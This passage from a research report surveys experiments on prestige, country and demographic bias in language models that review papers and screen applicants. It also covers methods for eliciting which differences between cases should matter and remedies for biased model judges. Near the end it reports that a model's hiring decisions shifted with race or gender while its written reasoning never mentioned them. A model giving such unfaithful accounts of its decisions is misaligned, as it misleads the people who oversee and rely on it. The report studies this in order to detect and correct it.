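| Reviewer's quality score | −0.6% |
| Reviewer's recommendation to reject | +0.5 percentage points (from 6.7% to 7.2%) |

The editor's lower scores are the best-supported result. They appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rise in the reviewer's rejections is barely significant (p = 0.045) and is not clear in any single field. The editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, against 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences, although Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation may count for more in biology because research there depends on expensive laboratories.

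The researchers also ran 500 reviews with no author listed. Adding an author raised the quality scores by about 1% and cut the reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the usual rate. Even an author from Bridgewater State seems to do better than an anonymous one, much as Popov's judges preferred "from Sergey" to a plain filename. However, 1.7 points is only eight or nine rejections in 500 anonymous reviews.

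### How a verdict can change more than a score

A score cutoff for rejection can by itself turn a 1% rise in scores into a quarter fewer rejections. Howell and colleagues instead infer that the author's identity affects the recommendation through something other than the paper's perceived quality. This is also possible, since the model gave its scores and recommendations in separate requests and they didn't have to agree.

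Suppose a reviewer's scores follow a bell curve, and the reviewer rejects any paper that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average, which is 6.7% of papers. If every score drops by 0.12 standard deviations and the cutoff stays the same, the reviewer rejects 8.4%. That is a quarter more rejections, caused by a change in scores that hardly anyone would notice.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for a score and a recommendation in the same response. If the model rejects papers from one kind of university more often than equally scored papers from another, the university's name is affecting the recommendation directly. A company that audited only its screener's scores would miss this effect, so companies need to audit whichever output decides who gets an interview.

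An audit that records only yes-or-no verdicts can miss small shifts in judgement, because most files are too far from the cutoff for such a shift to change the result. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They changed the candidates' qualifications and asked for judgements in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected the changes better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the résumés affected the choice. Names that signalled race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect.

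### Rounded and unrounded ratings

Published articles in a leading journal are rarely close to rejection. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had accepted. Nine models rated each paper with its author listed at one of eight highly ranked universities or one of eight lower-ranked ones.

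The two ratings were usually the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the fewest ties on accepted papers, but it still gave equal ratings in 67% of comparisons. It gave the highly ranked university the better rating in 25% and the lower-ranked one in 7%. All nine models leaned towards the highly ranked universities.

For seven of the models, the researchers could also see the probability of each possible rating. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7. Its most likely rating is 6, but its average rating is 6.4. If listing a more famous university changes the probabilities to 52% and 48%, the most likely rating is still 6, but the average rises to 6.48. This table compares the two measures for Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, on the accepted papers.

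| Measure | Highly ranked university rated higher | Lower-ranked university rated higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Average rating | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models behave well has hidden a bias without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because whole-number ratings turn small differences into ties. Excluding ties, one model favored the highly ranked university in 74% of comparisons by the most likely rating and 72% by the average rating. For the other six models, the two figures differ by at most about seven points on accepted papers, so the preference is about as lopsided either way. These percentages don't measure how strong the preference is, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of a whole point.

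Small preferences still matter near a cutoff. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a cutoff using the conference's acceptance rate and counted the decisions that changed when they added an author to an anonymous paper. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding an author at a highly ranked university turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances and 10.3% of acceptances into rejections. For an author at a lower-ranked university, the figures were 10.3% and 17.5%. The choice of university therefore changed each rate by six or seven percentage points, but many decisions changed with either kind of university.

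The models also tended to rate papers higher when the author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate, or had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none. Some reviews openly mentioned the author's background, unlike most of the explanations in the label-swap experiments. A Gemini review treated an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a sign of possible "resource constraints". Other reviews gave little-known universities the benefit of the doubt.

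### CVs, famous names and a null result

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score 500 scientific abstracts on ten criteria, first with only the author's name and then with a whole invented CV that was either impressive or unimpressive. They added a famous scientist's name to another 1,000 abstracts. Unimpressive CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering the scores. Impressive CVs had the smallest effect and did not significantly change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

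The size of these effects is hard to judge. Many abstracts had top marks from the start, so the detailed analysis looked for increases only in the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases only in the highest-scoring tenth. But an abstract with an unusually low score will tend to score higher after almost any change to the prompt, and one with an unusually high score will tend to score lower. A bland CV might therefore have produced some of the same changes, but the experiment didn't include one. Sajeva and Merialdo also compared abstracts bearing famous names with abstracts that had no author's name, so some of the benefit may come from having any name at all.

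*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reports no affiliation bias in five open models. The models guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each of 200 papers. They saw each paper with no author affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. This is weak evidence of fairness, because models that barely distinguish between papers have little chance to show a preference between their authors. The best accuracy was 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the models put most papers in the middle two tiers.

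### Universities and countries in applications

The closest experiment to the company's problem with foreign degrees is by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. Four models, the newest of them Claude Haiku 4.5, scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios that included graduate admissions, hiring research scientists and business loans. The candidates' other credentials stayed the same while the university changed. The average scores were as follows:

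| Prestige | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.53 |
| Low | Framingham State University: 7.47 | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache calculate that high prestige added 0.19 points and a US location 0.13, and conclude that models respond to both. But nearly all of the country effect comes from the 0.23-point gap between MIT and the Mexican university, while the gap between Framingham State and Guayaquil was only 0.02. MIT is also far more prestigious than the Mexican university, which ranks between 100th and 200th in the world, so the apparent country effect may actually be due to prestige. The experiment can't separate the two because it used only one university for each combination of prestige and country.

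In the hiring scenarios alone, prestige added 0.16 points and a US location added 0.19. In the admissions scenarios, both effects were small enough to be due to chance. Prestige added 0.28 points to scores for business loans, where a lender would have less reason to care about it. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that prestige mattered more for loans than for jobs, but it clearly raised scores in decisions that weren't about academic ability.

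In another experiment, the candidate had published either in *Nature* or in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. *Nature* added 1.94 points, while MIT added only 0.34 compared with Guayaquil. A deployer might accept the *Nature* effect but object to the MIT effect, since a paper in *Nature* is the candidate's own achievement and some evidence of the quality of her research.

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, asked 12 models to rate from 1 to 10 how well résumés matched jobs. They started with 400 real pairs of résumés and job descriptions and replaced the colleges with Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known ones. Swapping colleges affected the scores in more occupations than swapping names did. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, swapping colleges had a detectable effect in 40% of occupations, compared with 20%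 for swapping names.

These effects were often tiny, though. Llama 3.1's average scores were at most about 0.03 points higher for a historically Black college than for an Ivy League college. For GPT-4o, the published average differences for historically Black and women's colleges were all zero except one of 0.01. Opposite effects in different occupations could cancel out in these averages, but counting the occupations with any detectable effect can make a very small preference look widespread.

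A credential may also help some applicants more than others. In *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, models chose among invented candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements, and an elite degree helped women less than men. But in peer review, Howell and colleagues found that a prestigious university helped women more. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones. The company could therefore find that its screener treats foreign and domestic degrees equally on average but penalises foreign degrees when women hold them.

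Models sometimes favour disadvantaged people. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) found that models choosing among college applicants slightly preferred those from private schools and richer areas, but strongly preferred those who were the first in their families to attend college or who qualified for a fee waiver. Many colleges might welcome this, but if a college had told its model to ignore family background, the model would not be following that instruction.

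### When prestige predicts performance

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual by her group's average because that average is informative. It doesn't require dislike of the group. An employer may correctly expect graduates of a famous university to do better on average, yet still treat an applicant from elsewhere worse than her ability deserves.

Suppose 100 applicants from prestigious universities and 100 from other universities have otherwise identical files, and 55% of the first group and 50% of the second would do well in the job. If the company shortlists 100 people, a model that ranks applicants by their chance of success picks the entire prestigious group, 55 of whom would do well. If the model ignored the university, about 52 or 53 of its picks would do well. Using the university therefore adds two or three good candidates but excludes everyone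 in the other group, including 50 people who would have done well. The company may have meant to rule out that trade when it declared the degrees equal.

Howell and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning can't justify their results, because the papers were identical and so the university added no information. That is true for the researchers, who knew the papers were identical, but the model saw one paper at a time and couldn't check how carefully the authors had collected their data. None of these audits measured whether papers from Harvard prove reliable more often than equally convincing papers from Bridgewater State. If they do, the university's name helps the model predict how reliable a paper is, beyond what it can tell from the text.

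A model can also be wrong about how groups differ. Howell and colleagues had a second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the authors in their experiment. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, much more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at universities that do less research. It also gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with 41% and 54% nationally, so the gap in the invented CVs was nearly twice the real one.

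This doesn't prove that such beliefs caused the lower review scores, especially since a different model wrote the reviews. In exploratory tests with GPT-5.4 Mini, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that the model strongly associated elite Chilean surnames with prestigious institutions, rating them 73 out of 100 on average, against 56 for common surnames. But in 2,000 prompts about academic selection that used these surnames, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points.

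### From simulated files to real decisions

In most of these experiments, nobody's job or publication depended on the result. Howell and colleagues gave each paper a single author, while most real papers have several. A human editor would also normally make the final decision. Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for unpublished papers closer to rejection, but have not tested this.

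The models also go out of date quickly. Howell and colleagues collected their reviews between December 2024 and February 2025, and the revised paper appeared in August 2026. None of the experiments that swapped universities used a model as capable as the best ones now on sale. A company can't assume that a newer model has kept or lost the preference an older one showed, so it would have to repeat the test on its own screener each time it changes the model.

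Records of real decisions avoid artificial files but make causes harder to identify. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency's system, which shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of other EU candidates and 6.5% of candidates from outside the EU. The same system shortlisted people with degrees about 40% less often than high-school graduates. The likely reasons include employers wanting entry-level workers and candidates being a poor match for the vacancies. The gap by country could reflect bias, but differences of this kind could also explain part of it, and nobody tested the system with files that differed only in country.

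Few audits of either kind test whether the shortlist is any good. Castleman and colleagues point out that outside auditors rarely have a large collection of résumés with a known correct ranking, especially one that models haven't already seen in training.

### The missing test of recognised credentials

None of these experiments compares two credentials that an authority has formally declared equivalent. There seems to be no published audit of how language models treat online degrees, high-school equivalency certificates or officially recognized foreign degrees. Such an audit would be the most direct test of whether a model follows an intended equivalence. Comparing MIT with the University of Guayaquil is a poor substitute, because some employers would want a model to distinguish between them.

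The company could run such a test by preparing five versions of one application:

- a domestic degree;
- a foreign degree with a statement of official recognition;
- the same foreign degree without the statement;
- a recognised foreign degree that lacks a required statistics course;
- a domestic degree that lacks the same course.

If the screener follows the company's policy, the complete domestic degree and the complete recognised degree will get the same score. Removing the recognition statement shows whether it affects the score. The statement might even lower the score, since German employers in one experiment invited fewer applicants who enclosed a recognition certificate. The company would need to repeat the test with many universities, matched for prestige across countries, so that one famous name doesn't determine the result.

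The missing statistics course should lower the score by the same amount for both degrees. If the screener penalises the gap only in the foreign degree, it treats the two degrees unequally, even if it gives them identical scores when both include the course.

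## Studies of where people draw the line and whether models find it

The company can use a missing statistics course to test its screener only because someone has already decided that the course matters and the country of the degree does not. Two real applications differ in many other ways, and nobody has decided whether most of those differences matter. Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to make these decisions, and have tested whether language models can work out without help which differences people think matter.

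### A measure of similarity

The principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly got its standard mathematical form from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They assume a function d that gives the distance between any two people for one particular task. For a shortlist, let p(x) be the probability that applicant x gets a place. The requirement is then

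|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of applicants.

The company could set the distance at 0 for two applicants who differ only in where they took a recognised degree, which forces their chances to be equal. It could add 0.02 for each point of difference in their test scores. The chances of two applicants a point apart could then differ by up to two percentage points, and those of two applicants 50 points apart could differ by any amount. Because the limit grows with the difference, this avoids both the trouble with "close enough" and the need for a boundary between bands of scores. However, selection would become a lottery for many applicants, because chances that rise gradually from 0 to 1 leave many of them in between.

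The requirement guards against only one of the two ways to fail, since a model that rejects everyone meets it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that best serves the firm's aims among those that meet the requirement.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) requires a model to treat similar people similarly. This depends on d, a measure of the distance between any two people, and the paper says that justifying access to d is one of the most challenging parts of its framework. Nobody could write out all the distances by hand, because 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but acknowledges that no sample can guarantee the 2012 requirement for every pair.

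Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, collected judgements of similarity between American defendants from the COMPAS data. For each of two groups, African-American and white defendants, ten annotators judged whether the two people in each of 500 pairs were similar, without seeing their race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for one group and 0.51 for the other on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah then fitted a formula to the majority's answers that could also give distances for pairs nobody had judged.

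Judging two people to be similar does not determine how large a gap between their risk scores is acceptable. Sixty other people, half Black and half white, made 12,000 judgements about whether particular gaps were acceptable. By one estimate, the gap that a typical respondent was equally likely to accept or reject was 0.04 for Black respondents and 0.06 for white respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter summary of the same answers showed no clear difference between the groups.

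Shah's tests also show that a model can meet a limit on score gaps without changing its decisions. Suppose two similar defendants score 0.6 and 0.4, and anyone above 0.5 counts as high-risk. Dividing every score's distance from 0.5 by ten changes these scores to 0.51 and 0.49. The gap is now only 0.02, which most people would accept, but one defendant still counts as high-risk and the other does not. In the experiment, this rescaling cut violations from 22% of the tested pairs to none without changing any yes-or-no decisions. The rule of Dwork and colleagues prevents this if p is the probability of the final decision rather than a score.

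### Asking people which differences matter

Earlier work had trained models on people's judgements of which objects are alike. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to robot behaviour by showing people three movements of a simulated robot arm and asking which two were most similar. Training then moved the model's internal descriptions of those two closer together and the third further away, until the difference in distance reached a set margin. The researchers asked for comparisons because people are better at making them than at saying whether two things are similar in absolute terms.

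Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, answered 100 questions each. The resulting model was twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the two features that mattered, the arm's distance from a table and from a laptop. It also helped a robot learn the preferences of people whose similarity answers were not used in training. But an untrained network is a weak baseline, and the researchers told participants beforehand which two features to consider. Even so, some participants struggled when both features changed at once and they had to weigh one against the other.

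Similarity questions also can't establish that a principal wants two cases treated as strictly equal, because the answers only compare degrees of similarity. Suppose the company shows a recruiter three applicants: one with a degree from Leeds and a statistics course, one with a degree from Lyon and a statistics course, and one with a degree from Leeds and no statistics. If she pairs the first two, she has told the company that the country matters less than the course, but it could still matter to her. Training on her answer stops pulling the two together once the margin is met, so the model may still treat them differently.

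*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks users directly whether a difference should matter. If a household robot fails to fetch a glass mug, the system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot behave as the user wanted, and finds that the robot would have fetched a ceramic mug. It shows the user both versions and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the system makes copies of the user's demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on them.

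In a pilot with five users, none could pick out the relevant features better than chance from the failure alone. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about 12 simulated tasks, and they identified the cause of a failure significantly more often after seeing the altered version. In some tasks the altered feature did matter, such as going to the blue object and not the red one, and participants correctly rejected the change 79% of the time. In many of the other cases, their answers could have taught the robot to ignore something it needed.

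The company could use the same procedure by changing one detail at a time in a rejected application until the screener accepts it, then asking the hiring manager whether that detail should have counted. The manager would only have to judge the differences that affect the model, not foresee every irrelevant one. However, the procedure finds only differences that someone thought to vary, and it starts from failures that someone noticed.

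Language models have since replaced part of the questioning. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a user demonstrates a movement and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the robot's reward model whenever changing a number marked irrelevant changes its score. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but would lose information if GPT-4o marked one wrongly. With a penalty, the reward model can still learn from the demonstrations that the number matters.

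If the user says only "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the user was avoiding. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. But an application is much harder to divide into parts than 19 numbers, and a language model may fill in a vague instruction with its own assumptions.

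### Four ways to state an equivalence

A principal can write a rule, label pairs of cases, answer similarity questions, or give a rule with its reasons. The evidence on these methods comes from separate experiments on different tasks, so the comparison in this table relies partly on judgement.

| Method | Cost | Coverage of new cases | Room for misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Low | Every case its words seem to fit | Vague words and missing exceptions |
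| Labelled pairs | A judgement for each pair | Differences like those in the pairs | A label doesn't show which difference decided it |
| Similarity questions | Often hundreds of answers | Cases that vary in the same features | "More alike" is not "the same" |
| Rule with reasons | Low to moderate | New cases to which the reason applies | The stated reason may not be the real one |

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains a typical written rule. A model grades whether removing signs of a user's identity changed the substance of an answer, and it is told never to count differences in wording, organisation, tone, warmth, length or level of detail. This keeps the grader from flagging every paraphrase. But whether length is a surface difference depends on what the principal is looking for. If a chatbot gave one group of users systematically shorter and less detailed advice, a grader following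 this rule would overlook it.

Labelled pairs leave less to interpretation. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues let people state that two individuals should get roughly equal treatment, or that one should do at least as well as the other. An algorithm finds the most accurate model consistent with these statements. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), people judged whether a filter for toxic comments should treat two generated sentences alike, and a classifier learned to predict their answers for further pairs. The pairs covered only a fixed list of demographic groups, so good results on them might not extend to other changes. Training methods that alter the reward, such as that of Demir and colleagues, also require a judgment about which prompts deserve equally good answers.

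An easier alternative to human judgment is to let software measure similarity. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) tells a language model to give consistent answers to medical questions that lie close together in an embedding, a numerical summary of a text's meaning. This improved accuracy on an American medical exam. But two questions that differ by one decisive word could also lie close together, and a deployer that relied on these distances would be adopting someone else's idea of what counts as the same.

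Reasons help a model tell which of several differences decided a person's choice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people who preferred one robot movement to another also said why, for example because it "avoids collisions". The method turns the reason into a direction in an embedding and scores movements mainly along that direction. When misleading patterns in the training data disappeared or reversed, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods it was compared with. It also carried over to new tasks, since the same reason can apply to many tasks.

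The company's rule could also include a reason, for example that a recognised foreign degree counts as equal to a domestic one because an authority has checked the level of study. A model that understands this reason can see that the rule doesn't extend to an unrecognised degree from the same country, and that recognition establishes the level of a degree but doesn't make up for a missing statistics course. A few labelled pairs would not settle either case. But people can give reasons that don't match their behaviour, as German employers did when they said they preferred recognised qualifications, so the company should still test the rule on altered applications.

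### Whether models already know

A principal would not need to teach a language model which differences matter if the model already shared people's sense of them. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how models and human participants judged the fairness of different ways to divide resources. Models matched individual people's answers between 55% and 67% of the time, and advanced reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than some smaller ones. No model could match everyone, because the participants disagreed with each other. Models agreed with people most often when someone received a disproportionately small or large share, but people need the least help with those cases.

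The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests whether models can distinguish questions that call for treating two groups differently from questions that call for treating them the same. It has eight sets of 2,000 questions, each split evenly between the two kinds. Four sets concern facts, such as whether American law allows a synagogue to consider religion when it hires a director. The other four depend on values, such as whether an occupation needs a greater effort to recruit Black Americans.

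Each question has three possible answers: the first group, the second group or neither. *Difference awareness* is the share of "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of "equal" questions on which the model picks a group. With 1,000 questions of each kind, a model that picks the right group on every "different" question but also picks a group on every "equal" question scores 100% on difference awareness and 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000), or 50%, on contextual awareness. A model that never picks a group scores 0% on difference awareness.

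Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that asked for unbiased answers lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, and some models withdrew correct statements about which group was overrepresented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to find differences where there should have been none.

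Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize when a group difference matters but don't use this ability. People often answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. A model that has to work out both whether a group difference matters and what follows from it may likewise fall back on "treat everyone the same". If so, splitting the task should help. Zhang and colleagues first asked each model whether group membership was relevant. The model had to reply "liberty" for no or "difference" for yes, terms taken from the philosopher John Rawls. They then asked it to answer the original question.

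They ran this on the four sets about values with ten models, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In a further test, they replaced the model's first reply with either the correct label or the opposite one. The table shows the published scores averaged across the ten models.

| Subject | Difference awareness, one step | Difference awareness, two steps | All questions correct, one step | All correct, two steps | All correct, right label supplied | All correct, wrong label supplied |
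|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% | 77% | 38% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% | 76% | 56% |

Difference awareness rose on all four subjects, as the theory predicts. On affirmative action, however, the models made as many new errors on the "equal" questions as they fixed on the others, so the overall result did not change. In the first step, eight of the ten models answered "difference" to more than 96% of the questions, when the right share was 50%. The prompt may have encouraged them to replace one blanket rule with another, since it described the difference principle as arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, which sounds like affirmative action regardless of the occupation.

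GLM-5.1, one of the largest models, fits the theory better. It replied "difference" to 68% of the affirmative-action questions, and its overall accuracy on them rose from 55% to 71%.

On the two subjects about harm, the models improved overall, but they improved nearly as much with the wrong label, so the gain did not come from correctly judging whether group membership mattered. Part of it may come from the second prompt, which told them to exercise their own judgement. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the label made a large difference. Many of the models could therefore apply a distinction they were given but could not reliably draw it themselves.

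Zhang and colleagues also gave seven open models the same question with the right label and with the wrong one, and found the neurons, the small computing units of the network, whose activity changed most between the two. Switching off the "difference" neurons lowered difference awareness by 14 percentage points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.4. This is good evidence that the neurons help a model use a label in its prompt, but weaker evidence about whether the model can draw the distinction without one.

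When the models answered in one step, six of the seven had more activity in the "equal" neurons on over 70% of questions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a default towards equal treatment, but more "equal" activity apparently doesn't mean an equal answer. Llama 3.1 8B had more "equal" activity on 1,963 of 2,000 questions, yet its scores imply that it picked one group over the other on at least 1,200 of the 2,000 affirmative-action questions, the set on which the researchers had switched neurons off.

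Two features of the tests make it hard to say what the models lack. The right answer on affirmative action depends on which groups are underrepresented in an occupation, so a model may accept the principle but lack the figures. The models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Current models normally reason before they answer, and might do better on both the principle and the figures if the tests allowed it.

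The practical lesson for deployers is to show the model the distinction. Just one solved example of each kind, taken from the same set of questions, gave slightly better overall results than the two-step method, though the benefit varied greatly between models.

### Who decides

A clothes shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads treats a baseball cap and a hijab as equivalent. One of the legal questions that Wang and colleagues wrote distinguishes between them, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. The shop may ban the cap, but it has to consider an exception for the hijab. A woman who wears a hijab would be unlikely to consider the two equivalent either. If the shop trained a model to ignore the type of headwear when screening applicants, the model would do what the shop intended, but its decisions could be illegal.

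So the law can overrule a deployer that treats different cases as the same, just as the Court in *Test-Achats* overruled insurers that treated men and women differently. Dwork and colleagues went further, giving the firm no authority over the measure of similarity. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. The firm could pursue its own aims only within the limits set by that measure. In practice, regulators rarely supply such a precise measure, and the deployer has to fill the gaps.

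A model could use public opinion to learn which differences to ignore, but the public may disagree with lawyers. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. When asked which features such a tool should use, 17.5% chose the defendant's sex, 35.5% chose age and 6% chose race. Each participant also saw 14 pairs of defendants with similar records, one rated high-risk and the other low-risk, and said whether the difference in ratings was fair. People who saw the defendants' sex called it fair 54.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for people who saw only the criminal records.

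Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from legal and policy arguments, that a measure of similarity should take sex into account. They point out that violence is more common among men, and that showing people the defendants' sex had not significantly changed their judgements. Using sex to compare defendants is different from letting the tool use it to predict, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. But if sex adds to the distance between two people, a man and a woman with identical records may no longer count as similar, and an auditor would have no reason to question their different ratings. The researchers exclude race from the measure for this same reason.

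The participants had bachelor's degrees and came from an online survey panel, so they were not a sample of the people these tools rate. People closer to the decisions don't necessarily agree either. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) interviewed people with a stake in a tool that predicts child abuse and neglect, and they did not all agree on which individuals were comparable. A majority vote, such as the one Shah used to fit the formula, produces a single answer by discarding the minority's.

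Trying to satisfy everyone can require much larger changes to scores than satisfying one group. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One group's standard requires the first and second to be within 0.05 of each other, and likewise the third and fourth. Another group's standard requires the same of the second and third, and of the fourth and fifth. Meeting either standard alone requires moving no score by more than 0.1. Meeting both links all five people, so the first and last can be at most 0.2 apart, and even if they share the change equally, each must move by 0.4. The combined standard would therefore give similar scores to people whom both groups would allow to score far apart. If only one standard will apply, finding out which before changing the scores reduces the largest change from 0.4 to 0.1.

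## Experiments with instructions, hidden labels and second looks

Most deployers rent access to a model and cannot retrain it. They can still change the model's input or query it more than once, and researchers have tested several ways of doing each.

### Warnings and second looks

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared two remedies for biased judges. One is a warning that names and describes a bias before the judge reads the answers. The other is a second look, in which the judge gives its verdict as usual, considers whether the bias influenced that verdict, and judges again.

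The researchers tried both remedies on seven biases, with 500 cases for each. To test for authority bias, for example, they added invented citations to wrong answers but not to right ones. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to accuracy. For answer order, it shows the change in how often a verdict stayed the same when the researchers swapped the answers.

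| What might sway the judge | Claude: warning | Claude: second look | gpt-oss: warning | gpt-oss: second look | Gemma: warning | Gemma: second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.2 | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +15.2 |
| Order | −1.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 | −1.8 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| Majority opinion | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +4.4 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| Positive tone | +4.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
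| Authority | +11.8 | +5.6 | +11.6 | +11.2 | +23.8 | +14.6 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +4.4 |

The second look helped in 20 of the 21 combinations and the warning in 13, although changes of about a point could be chance. The exception was authority bias, where the warning worked better for all three judges. Their initial accuracy was also lowest on this bias, with Gemma right only 51% of the time.

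Claude Opus 4.6 originally got 106 of the authority cases wrong. The warning fixed 62 of them, while the second look fixed only 28. When reviewing its verdict, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim was false, but still reported no bias because the answer was relevant to the question.

A second look also works better when the prompt describes what to look for. When the researchers asked Claude only about "any systematic bias", the gain on length fell from 4.6 points to 0.8, and the gain on authority fell from 5.6 to 2.0. Describing all seven biases without saying which one applied raised the gains to 3.8 and 5.6.

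These results are weak evidence of selective invariance. In the authority test, the citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that had only learned to distrust citations would have scored perfectly. The tests of confident wording and formatting have the same design.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared judging procedures that don't mention any bias. In the most successful one, the judge reasoned step by step and filled in a scoring rubric, then did the same with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, a tie was recorded. On 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, this procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% but made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

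In each of 200 harder pairs, one answer was clearly better and the other was superficially appealing. Judging each pair in both orders, without the rubric or step-by-step reasoning, lowered the accuracy of all five judges by up to 11 points, because verdicts that differed between the two orders were counted as ties, and a tie was always wrong for these pairs. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

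### Whether instructions hold up in realistic prompts

An instruction that works in a short test may fail in the longer prompt a company uses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In short prompts, the instructions left almost no gap between groups.

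The researchers then added Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o now recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gap closed when the three commercial models were asked to reason first, but it reopened when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

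The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking 18 models for a short explanation slightly widened the average gap between ethnic and gender groups, but the effect varied by model and could be due to chance.

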